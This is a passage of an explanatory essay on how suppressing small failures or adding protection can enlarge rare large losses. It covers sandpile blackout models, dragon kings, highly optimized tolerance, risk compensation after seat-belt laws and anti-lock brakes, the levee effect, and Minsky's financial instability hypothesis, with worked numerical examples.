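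The same equations give the distance from the critical point, where each toppling causes one more on average and a cascade can go on almost indefinitely. Each toppling causes about 0.79 more with frequent triggering and about 0.99 more with suppression. A network that loses 5% of its moving grains would otherwise stay below the critical point, but the controller brings it very close to that point just by avoiding cascades.

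Whether suppression is a mistake depends on how damage grows with cascade size. If damage were proportional to the number of topplings, both policies would cause the same total damage, and suppression would be better because it allows more quiet days. Triggering is better only if a cascade ten times as large does more than ten times the damage.

Noël and colleagues tried two such cases, counting each quiet step as a gain of 1. In the first, each of the first thousand topplings in a cascade carried a penalty of 0.03 and each later one a penalty of 0.5, and the best policy let about 38% of grains start a cascade. In the second, the penalty grew as the cascade's size to the power 1.3, and the best policy let about 24% of grains start one. The right amount of suppression therefore depends heavily on how fast harm rises with size, which is hard to measure for real blackouts. A long blackout may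 spoil food, stop water pumps and close hospitals, while a short one is mostly an inconvenience.

The controller in this model also has few options. She cannot enlarge the nodes, drain sand between cascades or reduce the amount that arrives. A utility can build lines and charge more for power at peak hours, which reduces the load instead of postponing its release.

Connecting networks to each other can also make large cascades less likely. Brummitt and colleagues began with two almost separate sandpile networks and raised the share of nodes with a link to the other network from 0.05% to 7.5%. The chance that a cascade would spread across more than half of one network fell by 70%, because the other network could absorb some of the load, but small cascades became more common.

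Further links raised the risk again, because they let in more load from the neighbouring network and increased the total load that the two networks could hold. Even when the links protected each network as well as possible, the largest cascades across both networks together became larger. An owner who adds links to protect only her own grid may therefore make the largest blackouts in the region worse.

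Brummitt and colleagues also ran the model on the layout of two real grids in the southeastern United States, which have 439 and 504 connection points and are joined by eight lines. Their mathematical approximation still matched the simulations well. But the simulations treated load as sand, which moves only to adjacent connection points, while the failure of a real line can shift current onto lines far away.

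### Dragon kings and repair after failure

In the sandpile model, a large avalanche starts the same way as a small one and happens to continue. Some systems have "dragon kings", failures far larger than the rest and far more frequent than the power law for smaller failures predicts. They arise when a mechanism absent from small failures becomes dominant.

*Self-Organization of Dragon Kings* (Lin, Burghardt and colleagues, 2017) presents a model in which ordinary wear and repair produce dragon kings. Every node in a network has three neighbours and is either weak or strong. A weak node fails when one neighbour fails, and a strong node fails when two do. At each step, the model picks a node at random. A strong node becomes weak, while a weak node fails and may start a cascade. The model then repairs all the failed nodes, and each weak one has a small chance of coming back strong.

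A failure first spreads through a cluster of connected weak nodes and stops at the strong nodes around it. A large cluster is more likely to touch the same strong node twice, which brings that node down and lets the failure into the next cluster. Each additional cluster that fails makes further breakthroughs more likely. In the resulting dragon kings, more than 99.9% of the network fails. When Lin and colleagues changed the rules so that strong nodes could never fail, the dragon kings disappeared and the sizes of the remaining failures roughly followed a power law, with a cutoff at the largest.

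The first cluster can be small relative to the network. Lin and colleagues found that the first-cluster size that gives a dragon king a 50% chance of occurring grows roughly as the number of nodes to the power 0.59, so a network 100 times larger needs a first cluster only about 15 times larger for the same chance.

In this model, strengthening failed nodes slightly more often made dragon kings and other large failures much rarer. But some dragon kings remained unless crews strengthened every failed weak node.

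Lin and colleagues then changed where crews strengthened the network, while keeping the amount of strengthening about the same. In one version, crews picked a weak node at random and usually strengthened a node in its cluster. Dragon kings became more common than when crews strengthened nodes that had failed. A likely reason is that past failures show where the danger is, and crews who ignored them lost some of this information. A large cluster is more likely to contain the node that starts a cascade, and when that cluster fails, more of its nodes get a chance of reinforcement.

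Inspection worked even better, making dragon kings rarer by orders of magnitude. Crews sampled several weak nodes, measured the clusters around them and strengthened a node in the largest cluster, which required examining only a tiny part of the network. In this model, failures provide useful information, but a small search provides more and does not require anything to fail first. The result assumes that an inspector can recognise a weak node by looking at it, which may be the hardest part in practice.

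Dragon kings also limit what anyone can infer from small failures. Malamud and colleagues' method of estimating large fires from small ones would miss a giant failure with a different mechanism. Mikaberidze, Plaud and D'Souza (2023) showed in *Dragon kings in self-organized criticality systems* that such failures can occur even in a sandpile model. If load arrives in large steps and little of it drains away, the system can pass well beyond its critical point before a cascade starts, and the cascade then has far more load to release. In their sandpile and in a model of spreading infection, the largest safe step is proportional to the drainage rate raised to the power 2/3, so cutting drainage to an eighth reduces the safe step to a quarter. Draining load faster and adding it in smaller steps both reduce the risk.

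### Evidence from real grids

The rough power law in blackout sizes is weak evidence that grids organize themselves as sandpiles do, because power laws can also come from deliberate design against expected shocks, as in the theory of highly optimized tolerance. The North American blackout record also may not fit the sandpile model.

*For the Grid and Through the Grid* (2010), a review of smart-grid technology, quotes Hines and colleagues' finding that large blackouts in the United States did not become less frequent between 1984 and 2006, despite efforts to prevent them. In the Carreras and Dobson model, rising demand uses up each improvement, which would explain this flat trend. But storms or ineffective safeguards could also produce it. To test whether suppression backfires, we would need to compare grids that prevented many small blackouts with similar grids that prevented few.

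The model's picture of utilities is partly realistic. Demand grew for decades, owners have a financial reason to use their lines fully, and Lin and colleagues note that modern guidelines direct resources to where failures happen most. But planners also try to ensure that a grid can survive the loss of any single major component, so they upgrade some lines when they find a weakness by calculation, before anyone loses power. As they do more of this, the grid depends less on small blackouts to prompt upgrades.

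Large blackouts can also prompt much broader corrections than the model allows. In August 2003 a blackout spread from Ohio to Michigan, Ontario and New York. The joint US-Canadian inquiry found that an Ohio utility had let trees grow too close to its lines, and that its alarm software had failed without its operators noticing. In 2005 Congress provided for mandatory reliability standards to replace largely voluntary ones, and these applied even to utilities whose own lines had never failed. In the model, engineers upgrade only the lines that a blackout affected. The Ohio operators also lost their warnings because of a software fault, not because small blackouts had been suppressed.

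A model of overloaded lines cannot produce a cascade driven by excessive voltage. A European expert panel traced the blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 to such a cascade. Generators disconnected to prevent damage, which pushed the voltage higher and made others disconnect. Upgrading lines after ordinary blackouts would not necessarily have prevented this one.

Tolerating small blackouts would be a poor way to make a grid safer, even if the models are right about the danger. Utilities already measure the flow on their main lines and can see which ones came close to their limits on days when nobody lost power. They could upgrade those lines first, though regulators may be slower to approve the spending when customers have had no blackout to complain about.

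## Highly optimized tolerance: protection against expected shocks

In the sandpile and grid models, danger builds up over time until something fails. A designed system, however, can be vulnerable to a large accident from its first day, because its designers had limited resources and spent most of them on the shocks they thought likely. The physicist Jean Carlson and the engineer John Doyle developed this idea between 1999 and 2002 as the theory of highly optimized tolerance, or HOT. *Highly optimized tolerance* (Carlson and Doyle, 1999) attributes power laws in designed systems to a compromise between output, the cost of protection and tolerance of risk. In their account, even the best compromise allows an occasional very large loss.

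### The model forest

In *Highly Optimized Tolerance* (2000), a shorter paper with the same main title, Carlson and Doyle illustrate the theory with a forest on a grid of 32 by 32 squares. Each square holds a tree or is empty. A single spark then lands on one square and, as in the fire model of Malamud and colleagues, burns any tree there and every tree connected to it. The forester wants to maximize the yield, the average share of the grid that still has trees after the spark. Empty squares grow nothing, but lines of them act as firebreaks.

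If a forester plants trees at random on a grid, yield rises with the number of trees until they join into one patch that spans the grid. Planting more then lowers the yield, because one spark can burn most of the forest. She can do much better if she knows where sparks tend to land. If she knew the exact square, she could leave just that one empty. If every square were equally likely, she would divide the forest into equal patches.

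Carlson and Doyle studied a case in between, where sparks were most likely near one corner. Their program planted trees one at a time, always on the square that most increased the expected yield. This produced small patches separated by many firebreaks near the dangerous corner and large unbroken patches far from it. The yield was above 0.9.

Most sparks in this forest burn very little, but a rare spark far from the corner burns a huge patch. Fire sizes follow a power law, although the chance of a spark falls much faster than a power law with distance from the corner.

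The design has two weaknesses that a random forest does not have. A single tree growing in a firebreak lets fire through to the next patch. And if sparks become equally likely everywhere, large fires become more common than small ones. Carlson and Doyle warn that the model is "at best remotely connected with forest management". It leaves out regrowth and fuel buildup, so it cannot show whether putting out real fires increases the hazard later.

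### Dividing a fixed amount of protection

Doyle and Carlson (2000), in *Power Laws, Highly Optimized Tolerance, and Generalized Source Coding*, reduced the problem to a calculation without a map. A shock of kind i has probability pᵢ, receives an amount of protection rᵢ and causes a loss lᵢ. The designer has a fixed total of protection, R, and wants the smallest expected loss:

minimize p₁l₁ + p₂l₂ + …, where lᵢ = rᵢ^(−b) and r₁ + r₂ + … = R

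The number b measures how quickly protection reduces the loss. If b is 1, doubling the protection halves the loss. In a forest b is 2, because doubling the firebreaks in a region halves the width of each patch and so quarters its area. Doyle and Carlson also subtract a constant from each loss, so that full protection brings it to zero, but this does not change the best proportions for dividing the protection.

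At the best division, a little extra protection must reduce the expected loss equally wherever the designer puts it. Otherwise she could gain by moving some from one shock to another. The reduction per unit of extra protection is b × pᵢ × rᵢ^(−b−1). Setting this to the same value for every kind of shock makes rᵢ^(1+b) proportional to pᵢ, and therefore

rᵢ ∝ pᵢ^(1/(1+b)) and lᵢ ∝ pᵢ^(−b/(1+b))

With b = 1, a shock that is a hundredth as likely as another gets a tenth of the protection and does ten times the damage. Rearranging the second formula gives pᵢ ∝ lᵢ^(−(1+1/b)), which is a power law. If there are many kinds of shock and their losses are closely spaced across the range of sizes, the number of accidents with a loss of at least l falls as l^(−1/b).

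Suppose that b is 1, that there is one unit of protection, and that the next shock will be of a common kind with probability 0.9 or a rare kind with probability 0.1. If the designer splits the protection equally, either shock causes a loss of 2. From there, a little extra protection against the common shock reduces the expected loss nine times as much as the same amount against the rare one. The best split follows the square roots of the probabilities, which are in the ratio 3 to 1, so she should put 0.75 against the common shock and 0.25 against the rare one. The losses are then 1.33 and 4, so the expected loss falls by a fifth, to (0.9 × 1.33) + (0.1 × 4) = 1.6, but the worst loss doubles.

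If the probabilities are reversed, the expected loss is (0.1 × 1.33) + (0.9 × 4) = 3.73, while the equal split would still give 2. Her estimate doesn't have to be exact, though, because her design has a lower expected loss than the equal split as long as the true probability of the shock she expected to be common is above 75%.

### Robust yet fragile

Carlson and Doyle call such systems "robust, yet fragile". Alderson and Doyle (2010), in *Contrasting Views of Complexity and Their Implications For Network-Centric Infrastructures*, point out that neither word means much until someone specifies which property of the system should stay the same under which disturbances. The same system can easily be robust to one disturbance and fragile to another.

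One example is the Ariane 5 rocket, which carried two flight computers so that one could take over if the other broke. On its first flight, a software fault crashed the main computer shortly after launch. The rocket switched to the backup, which had crashed moments earlier for the same reason. The faulty code was left over from Ariane 4 and had no use at that stage of the flight. The backup protected the rocket against faults that affect one computer at a time, but not against a fault shared by both. A third identical computer would not have helped, but more checking of the software might have.

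The internet has a similar weakness. It can withstand the loss of a router or a line, but Carlson and Doyle describe it as extremely sensitive to bugs in network software. Alderson and Doyle add that the automatic controls that keep a complex system stable in normal conditions can cause extreme failures if they break or someone hijacks them. In that case the protection itself causes the damage, which is a separate danger from thin protection.

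Carlson and Doyle (2002), in *Complexity and robustness*, make the stronger claim that complex structure and robust yet fragile behaviour are inevitably intertwined. The two-shock example supports the claim about fragility only when the budget is fixed, so that better protection against one shock means worse protection against the other. If the designer has two units of protection instead of one, the best split reduces the losses to 0.67 for the common shock and 2 for the rare one. The rare shock then does no more damage than it did when the designer split one unit equally.

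### Designing against the worst losses

Disastrous fires are fairly frequent in the HOT forest even if the forester makes no mistakes about sparks or firebreaks. Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002), in *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, trace this to her goal of maximizing the average yield. She treats a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing the whole forest as no worse than the certain loss of a thousandth of it, whereas most people would accept a somewhat larger certain loss to avoid that chance.

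Newman and colleagues therefore gave the forester a penalty that rises faster than the burned area. In one version, a fire that burns half the forest counts about 19 times as much as one that burns a tenth. They call the result "constrained optimization with limited deviations", or COLD. On a 128-by-128 grid, this penalty lowered the average yield only from 0.904 to 0.900, and a much harsher one lowered it to 0.888. Large fires became much rarer, and fires that burned the whole forest disappeared.

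This caution barely raises the expected loss if the designer moves only a little protection away from the best split. In the two-shock example, suppose she gives two-thirds of the protection to the common shock and one-third to the rare one. The losses are then 1.5 and 3, so the worst loss falls by a quarter, while the expected loss rises by only about 3%, from 1.6 to 1.65. If she has the probabilities backwards, the expected loss is 2.85 with this split, compared with 3.73 with the original one.

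Newman and colleagues similarly expected COLD forests to be less vulnerable to gaps in firebreaks and unexpected sparks, because their largest patches are smaller. This was a conjecture that they did not test. They also warned that caution could reduce average performance more in other models.

Carlson and Doyle had noted that engineers commonly accept less than the peak yield in exchange for a margin of safety. *Optimal design with uncertainties* (2026) reports a similar trade-off in calculations of the best shapes under random disturbances. When the worst disturbances dominated the calculation, the designs became more conservative and lost some average performance.

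The extreme losses in the HOT forest come from a limited budget combined with a designer who cares only about the average, so good design need not produce them. Neither this designer nor a cautious one deliberately protects against a shock she has left off her list. The cautious designer may still be better off if her smaller patches happen to limit that shock too.

### What fire sizes can show

Doyle and Carlson compared their formula with records of 4,284 fires on US Fish and Wildlife Service land between 1986 and 1995. With b = 2, the formula implies that raising the size threshold tenfold should leave about a third as many fires at or above it, and this matched the records well. Under the standard self-organized critical model of forest fires, about 70% would remain. Yet Malamud and colleagues had used the same records as evidence for self-organized criticality.

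The match is weaker evidence for design than it looks. Doyle and Carlson acknowledged that nobody had laid out these forests to minimize the average loss, and that historical records of fires without human intervention show much the same pattern. They suggested that natural barriers might work like firebreaks, since a fire stops wherever it runs out of fuel. That may explain the pattern with little need for deliberate design.

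The theory also allows more than one slope. For a two-dimensional forest, Newman and colleagues derived a decline with exponent 3/2, far steeper than the 1/2 in the records. Manning, Carlson and Doyle, in *Highly Optimized Tolerance and Power Laws in Dense and Sparse Resource Regimes*, traced the difference to how densely the barriers are spaced. The decline is steeper where barriers are dense and fires small, and gentler where barriers are sparse. This resolves the contradiction, but it makes a measured slope a weak test of the theory unless someone also measures the barrier spacing.

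*Re-inventing Willis* objects that Carlson and Doyle had to assume other power laws to derive their own. The calculation above does assume one, namely that loss falls as a power of protection. Carlson and Doyle can reply that the geometry of patches and firebreaks justifies this assumption for forests. A bank or a rocket has no such geometry, so the assumption needs separate evidence there.

Other mechanisms can produce power laws without a designer. The survey *Complex Systems* (2011) describes a rich-get-richer mechanism, in which whatever is already large grows faster. According to *Power laws and Self-Organized Criticality in Theory and Nature* (2013), HOT and self-organized criticality differ mainly in how they explain large events. In self-organized criticality, a large sandpile avalanche is a small one that happened to continue, whereas in HOT, a large loss comes from a rare shock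 to a place with little protection. Large events therefore need different remedies in the two kinds of system.

Changing the system, or comparing different ones, reveals more than a list of accident sizes. Carlson and Doyle suggest that a system is probably HOT if a small rearrangement radically changes its behavior. They also looked at brush fires in California's rugged terrain, which may confine fires to narrower paths. HOT predicts that large fires are relatively rarer there, while the critical models predict the opposite, and the records agreed with HOT. But this is only one comparison, and brush and forest differ in more than terrain.

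### Why more small accidents would not help

In the HOT model too, protecting a system against common shocks can make its large accidents worse, but only because it uses up the budget for protection. A small fire in a dry pine forest also burns fuel that a later fire would have used, whereas a fire near the dangerous corner of the model forest does not divide the large patches elsewhere.

Suppose the designer in the two-shock example tolerates more small accidents and removes a quarter of a unit of protection from the common shock. If she doesn't use it elsewhere, the loss from the common shock rises from 1.33 to 2 and the loss from the rare one stays at 4. The expected loss rises from 1.6 to 2.2, with no benefit. If she moves the quarter unit to the rare shock instead, the loss from that shock falls to 2. The expected loss is then 2, which is still more than 1.6, so this makes sense only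 if she doubts her probabilities or gives extra weight to large losses.

Small accidents could show the designer which shocks are common, but in a HOT system they mostly confirm what she already believes, because she expected them. The shocks that would prove her wrong are the ones she has protected against least. Two rare shocks in a row would be strong evidence of a mistake, since they have a 1% chance if her probabilities are right and an 81% chance if they are reversed, but she would also lose 8 units. A forester could get similar evidence with much smaller losses by recording where lightning strikes, including the strikes that land on wet or empty ground and burn nothing.

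## Seat belts, brakes and levees: do protected people take more risk?

Drivers and homebuilders can react to protection by taking more risk, whereas sparks in the model forest fall in the same places wherever the forester puts her firebreaks. Some researchers have argued that people react strongly enough to cancel the benefit of the protection. Most of the evidence from roads points to a small reaction. Levees are a harder case because they encourage people to build houses on land that will eventually flood.

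### Offsetting behaviour and target risk

In 1966 the US government issued its first car safety regulations, which required seat belts and other devices in all vehicles. Engineering studies implied that road deaths would have been 20% higher without them. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that the rules had not reduced deaths. He estimated how many people would have died without the rules and got about the number who actually died. The rules seemed to have saved some people inside cars but to have led to more pedestrian deaths and more non-fatal accidents.

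Peltzman reasoned that a driver trades safety against other things he wants, such as arriving sooner. A seat belt makes a crash less dangerous to him, so he has less reason to drive slowly and pay attention. This reasoning predicts that riskier driving will offset some of the added safety, but not by how much. It also predicts more harm to pedestrians and cyclists, who face the riskier driving without a belt's protection.

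The psychologist Gerald Wilde went further in *The Theory of Risk Homeostasis* (1982), concluding that a population's accident rate ultimately depends only on the level of risk its members are willing to accept. According to the ILO Encyclopaedia (2011), this target level depends on what people expect to gain and lose by behaving safely or dangerously. Under the theory, if better brakes reduce the risk of driving below the target, drivers take more risk until the danger is back where it was. Brakes and belts therefore have no lasting effect on the accident rate, but a bonus for accident-free years might, because it changes the target.

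A driving-simulator experiment gave Wilde's theory some support. Twenty-four volunteers each drove four ten-minute sessions, with a high or low speed limit and a penalty of 50 cents or two dollars for causing an accident. As the theory predicts, they had more accidents when the penalty was lower, and about the same number under either speed limit. The experiment was small, and the volunteers risked only money.

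The theory is also difficult to refute, because nobody can measure the target separately from the behaviour it is supposed to explain. If deaths fall after a new safety rule, a defender can say that the target must have fallen too, or that people now take their risks somewhere other than the road. O'Neill and Williams, in *Risk homeostasis hypothesis*, reject Wilde's claim that road safety research had validated the theory. They quote him using "risk compensation" as another name for risk homeostasis, although compensation can be partial and homeostasis has to cancel the whole benefit.

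### The break-even point for a belt

A lap and shoulder belt reduces a front-seat car occupant's risk of fatal injury by 45%, according to *Occupant Protection in Passenger Vehicles* (2025), a fact sheet from NHTSA, the US road safety agency. The risk of dying in a given crash is then 55% of what it would be without the belt, so the wearer would have to crash 1/0.55, or 1.82, times as often to cancel the benefit, an increase of 82%. In general, if a device cuts the risk of death in a crash by a fraction e, crashes must increase by a fraction e/(1 − e) to cancel the benefit.

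In pickups, vans and SUVs, a belt cuts the risk by 60%, so crashes would have to rise by 150% to cancel the benefit. For someone already wearing a belt, a frontal airbag cuts the risk by only a further 11%, and a 12% rise in crashes would cancel that. Compensation is therefore much more likely to wipe out the benefit of a minor safety device than that of a major one.

These figures assume that crashes are no worse than before, but a driver who speeds up will have harder crashes as well as more of them. If he has 30% more crashes and each is 40% more likely to kill him, the added risk cancels the whole benefit of the belt, because 1.3 × 1.4 = 1.82.

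Any increase in crashes makes pedestrians worse off. In the 1980s and 1990s, about 35,000 people a year died inside vehicles in the United States and about 5,000 outside them. Suppose nobody had been wearing a seat belt, everyone then started wearing one, and crashes of all kinds rose by 10% as a result. Deaths inside cars would fall to about 21,200, while deaths outside them would rise to 5,500. Total deaths would return to 40,000 only if crashes rose by 65%. Even a much smaller rise would raise a serious question of fairness, since drivers would gain safety partly by putting people on foot in more danger.

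### What happened after seat belt laws

US states adopted seat belt laws at different times, starting with New York in December 1984, so researchers can compare states that had a law with states that did not yet. Cohen and Einav (2003) made this comparison for 1983 to 1997 in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*. They also had data on belt use, mostly from counts by observers at intersections.

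People are more likely to buckle up where driving is dangerous, so a simple comparison across states is misleading. States with more belt use had more deaths both inside and outside cars, which looks like strong evidence for Peltzman. To avoid this problem, Cohen and Einav compared each state with itself over time and considered only the changes in belt use that the laws had caused. A law increased use by about 11 percentage points if police could fine an unbelted driver only after stopping him for something else, and by about 22 points if they could stop him just for not wearing a belt.

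With these corrections, a 1% increase in belt use reduced deaths inside cars by about 0.13% and had no significant effect on deaths outside them. There could still be an effect on people outside cars, but the margin of error limits how large it could be. They estimated that raising national belt use from 68% to 90% would save 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year. At the unfavourable end of the 95% range for people outside cars, the same increase would kill about 280 more of them, far too few to cancel the benefit.

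The saving was still well below the government's estimate of 5,536 lives. Riskier driving could explain part of the gap, but so could differences between people who obey a belt law and those who ignore it. In 2023 about 92% of front-seat occupants wore belts in daytime surveys, yet by NHTSA's count 48% of those who died in front seats were unbelted. If belted and unbelted people crashed equally often and equally severely, that share would be only 14% to 18%. Lower belt use at night probably explains some of the difference, but people who don't wear belts also seem to have far more dangerous crashes. A law that mostly persuades careful drivers will save fewer lives than the 45% figure suggests, even if none of them starts driving less carefully.

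*Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2022) repeated the analysis with another 22 years of data. Laws that let police stop a driver for not wearing a belt reduced deaths inside cars by 5% to 9%. The weaker laws had smaller effects, which depended on the statistical method. In one set of estimates, the stronger laws reduced deaths by about 4% in the first year, which could have been chance, and by about 8% after four years or more. This counts against Wilde, because the reduction should have shrunk if drivers were gradually taking more risk.

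Anderson and colleagues mostly found no effect on people outside cars, such as pedestrians and cyclists. But when they gave populous states more weight, three of their four estimates linked the change from a weaker law to a stronger one with more deaths in this group, so a partial offset is still possible.

Earlier checks of Peltzman's result also gave mixed results, but most found that the safety rules had saved lives. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, pointed out that several researchers had found large reductions in occupant deaths where Peltzman, working from trends in published statistics, had found none overall. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some offset but concluded that the engineering benefit far outweighed it. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's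 Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's own model with richer data and found little or no offset.

In *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, Peltzman later called his study "a primitive piece of work" and said he would ask an undergraduate who handed it in to redo it. But he maintained that his critics accept the basic theory of an offsetting response and dispute only its size in particular cases. He seems to be right about this. The results from seat belt laws are hard to reconcile with a full offset, but they don't rule out a small one.

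### Brakes and other protection that drivers can feel

Better brakes may change drivers' behaviour more than seat belts do, because a driver feels the brakes respond many times a day but may never have a crash that shows him what the belt does. *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* (1991) quotes an argument from about half a century earlier that a driver with better brakes soon learns his new stopping distance and leaves himself the same relative margin as before.

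Researchers tested this with anti-lock brakes, which keep the wheels from locking when a driver brakes hard. In Munich, they randomly assigned taxi drivers to cabs with or without the new brakes and recorded accidents from 1981 to 1983. Without random assignment, cautious drivers might have chosen the cabs with the new brakes. The taxi company's cabs had 747 accidents in that period, and the rate was about the same with the new brakes as without them. In 1985 and 1986, the researchers studied the drivers' behaviour and identified six ways drivers compensated, including paying less attention because they felt safer and overestimating how much the brakes could do.

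This is some of the best evidence for a full offset, but taxi drivers are an unusual group. They drive all day, so they learn quickly what a car can do, and they earn more by finishing trips sooner. Anti-lock brakes also help only in the minority of emergencies where the wheels would have locked. If the brakes' benefit was small, a modest change in driving could cancel it, and three years of accidents at one company might be too few to detect a small benefit that remained.

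American crash statistics were also disappointing. NHTSA noted that an apparent increase in single-vehicle crashes had almost completely offset the advantage of cars with anti-lock brakes. Some researchers suspected that people with anti-lock brakes were driving faster. But these brakes can also cause some crashes even if nobody drives differently. A driver whose wheels don't lock can still steer, so if he swerves in a panic he may run off the road. On wet roads in five states, cars with anti-lock brakes were about 32% less likely to hit the car in front, but about 30% more likely to be hit from behind. A car that stops in a shorter distance gives the driver behind less room to stop.

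Racing drivers are a more extreme case than taxi drivers. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* examines Formula One from 1963 to 1973, when cars became safer but the estimated effect on the number of driver casualties was zero. Drivers responded most to changes that made a crash less likely to kill them. They knew exactly what had changed in their cars, and they could win races by using the extra safety to go faster.

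Most people have less to gain from extra risk. In 2019 Mahsa Esmaeilikia and colleagues reviewed 23 studies of whether cyclists ride more dangerously when they wear helmets. Eighteen found no support for the idea, three had mixed results, and the two that supported it came from the same laboratory. Many cyclists in these studies behaved more safely with a helmet, perhaps because cautious people are more likely to wear one.

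These cases suggest that compensation is strongest when people notice the protection, have something to gain from taking more risk and are free to do so. A commuter in heavy traffic who knows his brakes are excellent may still be unable to get to work any faster. This is only a rough guide. *An investigation of behavioural adaptation to airbags and antilock brakes*, a 1997 study of taxi drivers, noted that researchers knew little about which features of a safety measure cause people to adapt.

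### The levee effect

A levee is an embankment that keeps a river off the land beside it. The geographer Gilbert White argued in the 1940s that flood protection draws people onto the floodplain. He wrote that floods are acts of God, but flood losses are largely acts of man. After a levee stops the ordinary floods, the land behind it looks safe and becomes more valuable, so people build on it. As years pass without a flood, residents forget what one was like and stop preparing. If a flood eventually overtops or breaks the levee, it hits more houses and less prepared residents than it would have before the levee was built.

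This "levee effect" combines compensating behaviour with the loss of warning signals, and it also increases how much there is to lose. A driver with a seat belt may drive faster, but a town with a levee may put thousands more people in the path of a flood. Similarly, companies may deploy AI systems more widely once they think them safe.

In 2013 the hydrologist Giuliano Di Baldassarre and colleagues turned the argument into a mathematical model of a town beside a river. The town's memory of flooding jumps after each flood, more so after a damaging one, and then fades at a steady rate. People settle closer to the river as the memory fades and farther away when it is strong. After a flood, the town can also raise its levee if it can afford to. A higher levee makes floods rarer, so memory fades further and more people live near the river when the next flood arrives. Without levees, the town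 floods more often, but people live farther from the river and each flood does less damage.

A town's memory of its last flood depends heavily on the time between floods. If that memory faded by 5% a year, about 36% would remain after 20 years and less than 1% after 100. If a levee lengthened the usual interval from 20 years to 100, the town would lose nearly all of its memory of one flood before the next.

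The model shows that White's argument is coherent, but it doesn't show how strong the effect is in real towns, because the modellers choose how fast memory fades and how strongly people respond to it. Some independent evidence supports the argument. Between 2001 and 2019, most US counties that flooded more often were more likely to avoid building in flood zones. But these counties may also have stricter building rules, so memory may not be the whole explanation.

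### How much people build behind levees

The levee effect is hard to measure because governments tend to build levees where towns are already growing. In Olivehurst, California, for example, population and house prices rose quickly as engineers extended the levees between 2004 and 2011, despite a history of floods. But the region needed housing anyway, and officials had certified the levees, which took the town off the official floodplain and ended the requirement for homeowners to buy flood insurance.

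Georgic and Klaiber (2022), in *A Flood of Construction*, compared areas before and after they received levees with areas that had none. New levees increased the rate of housebuilding by more than 50%. The effect lasted for decades but weakened over time.

*Quantifying the interplay between levee construction and urban expansion within the floodplains*, by Ding, Lin and colleagues, compares the growth of built-up land behind thousands of American levees with growth in the surrounding counties. It uses about 70 years of annual land-use data, aligned by the year each levee was built. On average, growth accelerated more behind the levees, especially in the central and western United States. The results varied widely, however, and in some counties growth slowed after a levee was built.

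Ouazad and Kahn (2025), in *Time Consistent Infrastructure Investments*, covered an even longer period and found a less clear effect on population. They studied the levees that followed the Flood Control Act of 1936, which protected about 5% of US land, by comparing neighbourhoods just inside and just outside the protected areas from 1940 onwards. House prices rose on the protected side, but population density increased in some versions of the analysis and fell in others. Protection can therefore make houses more expensive without bringing in more people, though a flood would still destroy more value.

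Ouazad and Kahn also consider what happens if people expect the government to protect any place where enough of them settle. The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott had used floodplains to illustrate this problem in 1977. A government might prefer that nobody build on a floodplain, but if it will give in and build a levee once the houses exist, people have good reason to build them. This is moral hazard, as with bank bailouts. In Ouazad and Kahn's simulations, when the government could not commit in advance, it built a much larger levee system and three to four times as many people moved onto the floodplain as when it could.

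Levees also affect how well people recover from floods. After a levee goes up, the share of American households with flood insurance falls by about 20%, and a family without insurance may be unable to rebuild. Levees can also push water onto land they don't protect, where they reduce the value of affected homes by about 1%. Like the pedestrian, the owners of those homes bear extra risk from someone else's protection.

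### When a levee increases expected losses

Suppose a levee reduces the annual chance of a flood from 1 in 20 to 1 in 100. Floods are then a fifth as frequent, so expected losses rise only if the average damage per flood becomes more than five times as high. If the levee reduced the chance only to 1 in 30, expected losses would rise if the average damage increased by more than half.

Going by Georgic and Klaiber's result, the increase in housing behind a good levee seems to be well below the fivefold threshold. If builders put up new houses 50% faster, the total number of houses would be at most 50% higher than without the levee, because some were already there. If damage is proportional to the number of houses, expected losses would fall by at least 70%, because the drop in the number of floods would more than offset the greater damage from each one.

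This is too optimistic, because the levee stops the smaller floods but not the larger ones. Suppose a century normally brings five floods, four that do 1 unit of damage each and one that does 4, for a total of 8 units and an average of 1.6 per flood. The levee stops the four smaller floods, leaving 4 units of damage. Average damage per flood is now 2.5 times its old level, although nobody has built anything, because of the same selection effect. To bring the total back to 8, the damage from the remaining flood only has to double. With 50% more houses, it would do 6 units of damage, so the levee would still reduce losses, but by 25% instead of 70%.

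If the largest flood did 10 units of damage instead of 4, the century's total without the levee would be 14. With the levee and 50% more houses it would be 15, so the levee would slightly increase losses. Whether a given amount of extra building outweighs the levee's protection depends on how much of the total damage comes from floods that the levee cannot stop. Losses with the levee would be higher still if damage per house also rose, for example because residents no longer prepare or because water pours quickly through a broken levee. Expected damage leaves out the value of living and working on the land, which is usually why people wanted the levee.

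A town can keep its levee and still limit the extra exposure by restricting building on the lowest land, and the government can keep requiring flood insurance behind levees. Ding and colleagues found that the faster growth behind American levees has gradually reversed, and suggest that laws and regulations may be the reason. In Ouazad and Kahn's model, levees around dense city centres are a better choice than levees on open land at the edge of a city, because they protect many existing residents and encourage less sprawl.

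## Financial stabilization, bailouts and calm before crises

Banks and their lenders can come to rely on government rescues much as a town relies on its levee. Even when nobody has promised a rescue, a long period without losses can lead people to borrow more. Evidence supports both effects. But a failing bank can cause sound ones to fail, so allowing small failures in banking is much more dangerous than letting small fires burn in a dry pine forest.

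### How calm leads to debt

Minsky (1992), in *The Financial Instability Hypothesis*, sorted borrowers by how they expect to repay. Hedge borrowers can pay both interest and principal from their income. Speculative borrowers can pay the interest from their income but need a new loan when the old one falls due. Ponzi borrowers don't have enough income to pay even the interest, so they have to borrow more or sell assets.

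Suppose a building earns $60,000 a year after expenses and loans cost 5% a year. A cautious buyer pays $1 million for it and borrows half. In the first year she owes $25,000 in interest and $25,000 in principal. She is a hedge borrower because the rent covers both.

After several years with few defaults, lenders ask for smaller down payments, and buyers bid the price of similar buildings up to $1.25 million. A second buyer borrows $1 million. The rent covers his interest of $50,000, but he could not repay the principal in five years' time, so he is counting on a new loan. Later the price reaches $1.6 million and a third buyer borrows $1.44 million. Her interest is $72,000, which is $12,000 more than the rent. She can borrow the difference as long as the building gains about 1% a year in value.

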